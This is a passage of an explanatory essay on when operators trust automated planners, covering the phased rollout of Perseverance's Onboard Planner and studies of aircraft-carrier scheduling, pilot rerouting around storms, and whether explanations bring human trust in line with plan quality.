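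Perseverance's scientists still cannot ask for an activity to happen "near noon". The flight software can handle a preferred time, but *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists this among the functions that the mission has not switched on and will not switch on. The benefit did not justify the work of testing the function and preparing staff to use it. MAPGEN's users complained about the same gap nearly twenty years earlier, and Perseverance's scientists have to use the same workaround, which is to narrow the time window.

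The planner also misses some energy savings that a person would notice. Hazelrig and colleagues warn that operators who expect it to minimise heating or the rover's time awake might be surprised by how "dumb" it is. Nine times out of ten, an activity starts as early as its window allows. If a scientist allows an arm measurement at any time from 9:00 to 14:00, the rover will probably make it at 9:00, when the arm is coldest and takes longest to warm up. The same measurement would use less energy in the early afternoon.

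JPL knew about this from the start. Moffi and colleagues write that the software is "not an optimal planner" and only has to deal with the biggest sources of waste. The team trained users to expect early starts, and Hazelrig and colleagues thought it better still to give them a tool on Earth that adjusts the plan to save energy within their time windows. Operators who know about the early starts can plan around them instead of searching for a hidden reason for them.

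Other quirks were too complicated to teach. If the rover is colder than expected, heating takes longer, and an activity with little flexibility may miss its window. COCPIT therefore adds a "helper" activity when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility. The helper makes the rover wake up and start heating 20 minutes earlier, which uses some extra energy. Hazelrig and colleagues preferred to automate such precautions because training the whole team to apply them consistently would have been "a nightmare".

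### A gradual release

JPL started developing the system in 2016 and hoped to use it within 90 days of the landing, but it paused the work from April 2020 to May 2022. Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that the delay let the testers use plans from about 500 Martian days of ordinary operations. The testers completed 182 test cases and filed 59 problem reports.

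The Onboard Planner's first trials on the rover took place between May and July 2023. In the first trial, it had control for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities. The second added sleep, heating and radio passes. In the third, the planner ran a whole day of real science and engineering work.

The mission also had to prepare its staff. Over 150 people attended a "flight school" of seven sessions, with more than ten hours of material. Teams rehearsed planning with the new tools, and in August 2023 they held a two-week readiness test with realistic shifts and a full-scale test rover on Earth.

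According to Moffi and colleagues, the scientists feared that a "shiny & new" system would harm the science by diverting attention to investigating its behaviour. Waldram records that the team told them the planner would adjust the times, but they would still control what each activity did and when it was allowed to happen. The team also said the effort would be worthwhile because the planner saved power, which would matter more as the rover's power source weakened with age.

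When the planner took over in October 2023, activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but the mission required them to stay in the order that staff had chosen. JPL compares this first phase to an accordion. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, explain that the ground software automatically added constraints to every plan to keep the order and limit how far activities could move. They considered the extra work of writing this software worthwhile because it built trust and let testing of the other functions continue.

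In the second phase, the planner could reorder activities within limits set by the users, extend drives and fit in optional activities. The mission dropped most of a planned third phase because the simpler version already saved enough.

For about the first six months, a specialist called the OBP Chair joined the planning shifts. This person knew how the planner behaved, checked its new files and reconstructed what the rover had done. Waldram says having an expert in the room helped make up for gaps in training. The mission team always intended the job to be temporary and later divided its duties among other engineers.

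The team also agreed in advance on when it might go back to the old method. It would accept a ten-hour shift on the first day, but would reconsider if several single-day plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours. If the heating behaved strangely at all, the team would probably return to fixed times. Staff who doubted the planner therefore knew that the mission could abandon it.

### Approving a plan without knowing its times

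The team used to approve a timetable, but with the Onboard Planner it approves a list of activities with their conditions. Nobody on Earth can check the final schedule before the rover carries it out. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the rover revises its schedule 16 times a day on average.

The developers first thought they would have to simulate every way a day could unfold. In practice, staff simulate the most likely case and deal with real problems as they arise. Hazelrig and colleagues say this is usually enough, because the activities' constraints leave few ways for the day to go. For example, most cameras work only in daylight, and several instruments share the same mast or arm. The rover also keeps the layers of protection that would stop a dangerous command sent by a person.

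The team built software that turns data from the rover into a copy of the plan with the actual times, so staff can see afterwards what happened. A MAPGEN user had to defend each decision beforehand, whereas Perseverance's staff mainly need to be confident that every permitted schedule is acceptable, and can look into surprises the next day.

### Results and problems

The Onboard Planner had carried out 257 plans over 429 Martian days by 29 January 2025, and more than 400 over more than 700 days by that December. The mission has gone back to the old method only in special circumstances, such as software updates and the period when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars.

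Some benefits appeared quickly. About two weeks after the planner took over, the rover failed twice to collect a rock sample. The planner shut the rover down after each failure instead of leaving it awake until the scheduled time. Moffi and colleagues estimate that this saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge, so the team could try again the next day instead of spending it recharging. In the first year, the planner also added nearly 800 metres of driving.

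Optional activities became popular too. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, in which the rover completed 96% of its optional activities. One scientist wrote that "'optional' is our friend" after the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. This was partly luck, because the planner had no information that the earlier time was better and could just as easily have moved the filming to a worse time within the allowed window.

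Staff also use optional activities to get around the power model on Earth, which tends to underestimate how much charge the rover will have. The model doesn't count these activities, so staff can add work that it would otherwise rule out, and the rover usually has the energy for it.

Between October 2023 and March 2025, 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports concerned the new system. Waldram counted anything that was new compared with the old way of working, so the 25 include reports about procedures and ground software as well as the planner. Six of the reports involved failed activities, and staff caught far more of the problems on the ground than on the rover. None led the mission to stop using the planner. It is hard to say whether 25 is a lot without a comparable count for the old method.

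Planning also took 6.5 hours on average, longer than JPL's target of five, although Hazelrig and colleagues report less than six hours for single-day plans.

Some faults were particularly confusing for experienced staff. The mission used three inconsistent power models, and workarounds in the heating software used up safety margins that operators could not see. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that, as a result, the rover sometimes seemed to disobey the laws of physics. They say that people tolerate the helplessness this causes only because the benefits are so large, and that an autonomous system needs plenty of goodwill and "wins" to survive its failures.

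### Why did they accept it?

Connell and colleagues say that agreeing on the new process and earning trust were often harder than developing the software. Waldram thinks trust came once operators were used to entering constraints, developers had confirmed that the ground software represented those constraints correctly, and the mission was saving time and energy. He doesn't list explanations of failed activities among these reasons. Crosscheck may still have mattered, since staff had been able to use it with Copilot for more than two years by then, but JPL's accounts don't show how often they used it or whether it changed anyone's mind.

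No one can tell how much each of these influences mattered, because the same people had the training, the explanations, the gradual release and the expert in the room, and saw the energy savings within weeks. The mission never tried leaving one of them out. Almost all the evidence also comes from the people who built or introduced the system, and JPL's talks describe it as "overwhelmingly successful". The record of continuous use is more convincing than their praise, because the mission had a working alternative and had agreed on reasons to return to it. But the mission made that choice as a whole. An individual Perseverance operator could not go back to fixed times, whereas a MAPGEN user could ignore "plan everything" if she didn't like it.

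The Onboard Planner also has a less contentious job than "plan everything" had, because it rarely has to choose between scientists' requests. People make most of those choices before it runs, and the activities it may drop for lack of time or energy are mainly ones their owners have already marked as optional.

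## When are experts right to doubt an automated plan?

Perseverance's team accepted its planner, but people can accept a poor planner or reject a good one. In mid-2020, Alaska Airlines began a six-month trial of Flyways, a program that suggests improvements to a route as a dispatcher plans it. Aerospace America reports that dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions and that the airline then agreed to license the software for several years.

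That figure doesn't show who was right about the other 68%. The dispatchers may have turned down good routes because they couldn't see why the software preferred them. They may also have known about problems the software had no information on. Either reason could also explain why the rover staff avoided MAPGEN's "plan everything" function.

Imagine two dispatchers who each receive 100 suggestions. Half of the suggestions would improve the flight and half would make it worse.

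| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Better routes accepted | 30 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Worse routes accepted | 2 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Total accepted | 32 | 32 |

Anna and Ben both accept 32% of the routes, but Anna can tell good routes from bad ones, while Ben's choices are no better than chance. Anna also rejects 20 routes that would have helped, perhaps because she doesn't understand them. So the same expert can be right to doubt some plans and wrong to doubt others.

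### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether experts' doubts are justified, someone would have to compare the experts' plans with the planner's under the same conditions. The comparison would have to include the plans experts rejected, which nobody normally carries out.

The comparison would also need a measure that is independent of both the planner and the expert. If researchers judge the plans by the planner's own objective function, the planner will nearly always win. The expert's colleagues would probably favour plans that look like their own. For an airline, a fairer measure might combine fuel burned, delay and encounters with dangerous weather.

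Researchers could also show a plan to two groups of experts and explain it to only one. If experts reject good plans because they can't follow them, the group given the explanation should be more willing to accept the plan. If the plan leaves out something important, a good explanation may only make the omission clearer, and the experts will still want a different plan.

### Rules of thumb on an aircraft carrier

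Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) came fairly close to such a comparison in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*. They studied the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, where supervisors have to reorder launches and landings when something breaks. At the time, the supervisors did this without planning software, using rules learned from experience.

The researchers consulted more than two dozen experienced naval personnel and wrote down nine of these rules. The rules include changing the schedule as little as possible, spreading work evenly across the deck and landing an aircraft with a fuel leak early. An aircraft with a hydraulic leak should usually land late, because it may block the landing area. The researchers then applied the rules to example problems in front of the people they had interviewed, who corrected any mistakes.

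The automated planner used integer linear programming, a method that turns a problem into whole-number choices and searches for the best-scoring combination. Here each choice was whether a particular aircraft should start a particular task at a particular time. The planner tried to minimise the sum, over all tasks, of

aircraft's priority × time at which the task finishes

Every aircraft started with a priority of 3, which rose to 5 if the aircraft developed a leak. Plans also had to meet safety rules, such as not launching from two neighbouring catapults at once. The planner stopped searching after about half a second, but its plans scored, on average, within about 2% of the best possible.

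One operator replanned three situations in a simulation, using only the experts' rules in some runs and the planner in others. Each combination of situation and method ran 30 times because the simulation varied how long tasks took. The table gives the average time to complete all the launches and landings.

| Situation | Experts' rules | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| A catapult fails while 20 aircraft are launching | No significant difference | No significant difference |
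| Two of 20 returning aircraft develop leaks | 55.5 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| One of 18 returning aircraft leaks fuel while two others must launch | 45.9 minutes | 47.2 minutes |

Ryan and colleagues also measured things like crew workload and time spent waiting to land. Across the three situations, the experts' rules did better on 11 of 17 measures, the planner on three, and they tied on the other three. Most of the differences were small. After the catapult failure, for example, the planner's schedules kept each crew member active about a minute longer.

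The planner's choices differed from the experts' because it used average times for the crew to reach an aircraft, since tracking each person would have made the problem too large to solve quickly. The experts' rules had developed on real decks and, according to the researchers, already took crew movements into account.

In the third situation, the planner changed the landing position of almost every aircraft. Each change caused a small delay, which spread to other aircraft. The researchers had not deliberately built these delays into the simulation, and the planner had no information about them. The supervisors' reluctance to change a schedule saved time here, although an observer might have put it down to habit.

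The second situation gives more support to the planner. The aircraft with the fuel leak moved forward 11 places in the landing order under the experts' rules, and one place under the planner's plan. It landed safely under both plans, and the planner's took about a minute less overall. Ryan and colleagues suggest that deck schedules may be more flexible than the experts assume.

Thirty runs can't show that the experts' extra caution was unnecessary, though. Suppose the planner's schedule had a 1% chance of losing the leaking aircraft in each run. The chance of seeing no loss in 30 runs would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the experiment would probably have missed a risk that a supervisor would gladly spend an extra minute to avoid.

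The researchers chose the measures because the US Navy doesn't routinely assess how well its decks run. They had also built the planner, so any bias would more likely have favoured the planner. But one measure favours the experts, since it rewards landing the leaking aircraft early, as their rule requires.

Naval staff reviewed the simulation and considered it accurate, but there was too little published data to validate it formally. The experiment also tested a written version of the experts' rules, so it can't show how well supervisors themselves would have done. They might have applied the rules less consistently under pressure, or used knowledge that the nine rules leave out. For example, Ryan told MIT News that a deck handler who knows a pilot has a history of shaky landings may move him up the order to leave time for a second attempt.

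### When pilots trusted a poor route

Experts can also doubt a plan too little. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

The researchers divided the pilots into three groups of ten. One group sketched routes on a map, and the software calculated the fuel and arrival time. A second group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third group had both tools, and the software also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem. All the pilots worked on the same four flights.

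| Choice | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: took the software's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Flight 2: took the faster northern side | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Flight 3: took a poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Flight 4: took the shorter northern side | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

On the second flight, pilots could pass north or south of a line of storms. The storms to the south looked smaller, but the headwinds on that side were strong, so going south took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Four of the pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south, and three pilots in that group never looked at the map of winds. These pilots would have been wrong to distrust a suggestion to go north.

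The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, exposed a weakness in the software, which treated the weather forecast as certain. When a pilot asked it to avoid all turbulence and rain, it sent the aircraft east between two severe storms, through a gap that could close if they grew. When the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, it chose a safer route to the west.

Four of the ten pilots who automatically saw the eastern route accepted it, compared with one of the ten who only sketched. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.3). Layton and colleagues still consider it a serious warning, partly because their records of the pilots' thinking help to explain it.

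Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored alternatives in a different direction from the software's suggestion, more than in either of the other groups. But several rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end, then went back to the software's suggestion without examining it as critically. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer to go west.

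The first flight suggests how sketching may have helped. Pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each point. At one fork, they zoomed in and saw how close the shorter path came to the storm, which led many of them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten took a path farther from the storm. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. Both paths were reasonable on that flight, but pilots looking at the national map had less reason to think about uncertainty.

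Sketching didn't reliably produce good plans either. One pilot on the third flight went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than he would have by going west. Another chose the poor eastern route without the software suggesting it, because he picked one point at a time and never compared the whole route with a western one.

*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports on 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. It concludes that a suggestion early in a person's own analysis can affect how she understands the situation and judges the alternatives. Asking an expert to approve every plan is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the plan may influence what she looks for when she checks it.

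These experiments and the carrier study suggest that experts' doubts deserve the most weight when they concern something the planner leaves out. On the carrier, the experts' rules helped most when they covered factors the planner lacked, such as the drawbacks of changing the landing order. The pilots who took a wider path on the first flight likewise allowed for forecast errors that the software did not account for. People did worse when they had to search through many possible routes and compare fuel, time and wind on each one. A dispatcher who says the forecast is unreliable in this area therefore has a stronger case than one who says there must be a shorter route.

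### Does explanation bring trust into line with quality?

Explanations should help experts trust good plans and doubt bad ones. A method that makes people trust every plan more would also increase their trust in bad plans, such as the eastern route to San Antonio.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested explanations from software agents that choose actions using beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card so it can get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card lists six things, including that it wanted kitchen coffee, that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that it preferred the kitchen to a shop. If someone asks why it didn't borrow a colleague's card instead, the answer needs only two things, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

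Winikoff recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 104 people. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. Some received full explanations, some the shorter contrastive ones, and some none. After each situation, they said whether they thought the system had done what it should.

In two of the six situations, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with no explanation. In the other four, the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both systems, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

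When participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly, they tended to prefer the full one in the same two situations where it had reduced confidence. Asking experts which explanation they prefer may therefore be a poor way to find out how explanations affect their judgement.

Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce confidence, and regards the systems in the study as trustworthy. On that view, the people with full explanations became more doubtful without good reason. But the study can't show whether an explanation would have helped them notice a real mistake, because testing that requires some of the plans to be wrong.

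Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people recruited online to judge both correct and incorrect plans for a robot that moved balls between rooms. Some plans came from the conventional planner Fast Downward, and all of these were correct. The rest came from the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of these to be wrong. The results therefore concern how people respond to errors and provide little evidence of how well current language models plan.

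Before participants learned whether each plan was correct, their average trust was 5.7 out of 7 for Fast Downward and 4.0 for the language model. Afterwards, it was 6.3 and 3.9. Trust followed quality fairly well, but the task made that easy because the plans were short enough to check by reading and participants soon found out whether they were right. A dispatcher who rejects a route, by contrast, rarely finds out how the flight would have gone.

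Even so, participants wrongly rejected about one in eight of Fast Downward's plans. The puzzles were simple and had correct answers, so the participants can't have detected a missing priority or an error in the domain model. They misjudged good plans, and people seem likely to make the same mistake with longer plans that are harder to check.

In another part of the study, the language model's plans came with explanations of any mistakes. Participants judged 88% of these plans correctly, compared with 76% of its plans without explanations. Their trust did not change significantly. Chen and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people see a planner's limits without making them trust it more.

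The improvement in accuracy is weak evidence for this. People in the explanation condition judged each plan after the software had shown them whether it was correct, while those without explanations judged it beforehand. Surprisingly, the explanation group still got 12% of the answers wrong. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, already knowing the mistakes, whereas a planner that has made a mistake usually can't describe it.

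Participants could also ask the language model to revise its plan from a point they chose. Their average trust was 4.5 after revision and 3.9 without it, but they judged only 69% of the plans correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern holds in larger studies, it would be a concern for mixed-initiative planning, because people might trust a plan more after helping to change it, even if the plan was no better.

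Neither study tested experts on operational plans. Expertise could change the results in either direction. A dispatcher can compare an explanation with what she knows about the weather, so she may benefit more from a detailed one. But she may also have less patience with an explanation that mostly repeats what she already knows.

### Ways to settle a doubt

An expert who doubts a plan can often test the doubt directly, without needing a better explanation. The best test depends on what she thinks is wrong.

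If an expert doubts that the plan will work as predicted, a simulation can help, provided it includes something the planner left out. The carrier simulation revealed the drawbacks of rearranging the landings because it tracked each aircraft across the deck. A dispatcher could test the eastern route for the San Antonio flight against 20 plausible versions of the forecast. If the gap between the storms closed in six of them, she would have a strong reason to choose the western route.

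An expert who thinks the planner has overlooked a condition or a priority can add it as a constraint and ask for another plan. The deck handler could require the pilot with the shaky landings to be among the first five to land. If the new schedule takes 20 seconds longer, she will probably accept the delay. If no valid schedule exists, she can find out which other requirement conflicts with hers. She then knows what she would have to give up to act on her worry, but not how likely the pilot is to need a second attempt.

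If an expert suspects that a better plan exists, she can propose one and compare the two. A pilot who favoured the southern route on the second flight would quickly have seen that it took eight minutes longer. If her plan is better, her doubt was justified, as long as both plans are valid and she accepts the measure used to compare them. If she can't find a better plan, she may still be right, unless the planner can show that none exists by that measure.

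Layton and colleagues suggest that the software could offer the best route on each side of a storm instead of a single recommendation. The pilot would then have to look at the weather to choose. They also warn that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

Some doubts will remain after all these tests. On the fourth flight, going north of a storm saved three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel, but the storm was slowly moving north. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route at a different altitude. Layton and colleagues concluded there was no objective way to say who was right. Better forecasts could narrow the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide how much fuel and time a given reduction in risk was worth.

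Rare dangers are also hard to test for. If a planner's routes led to a serious incident once in every 1,000 flights, an airline would need about 3,000 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An expert who worries about such an incident may go years without evidence from the flights that she is right or wrong, and if she is wrong, her caution wastes a little fuel each time.

Doubts are hardest to judge when the expert can't explain them. A carrier supervisor might dislike a schedule because it changes too many things, without knowing why that usually causes trouble. The experiment gives some reason to take such a feeling seriously, but Ben could claim to have one about every route he rejects. To learn which doubts are sound, an airline could record each rejected suggestion and later use the actual winds and storms to estimate how that flight would have gone. After a few hundred flights,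 the airline would know much better whose doubts to trust, at least about fuel, delays and common kinds of bad weather.
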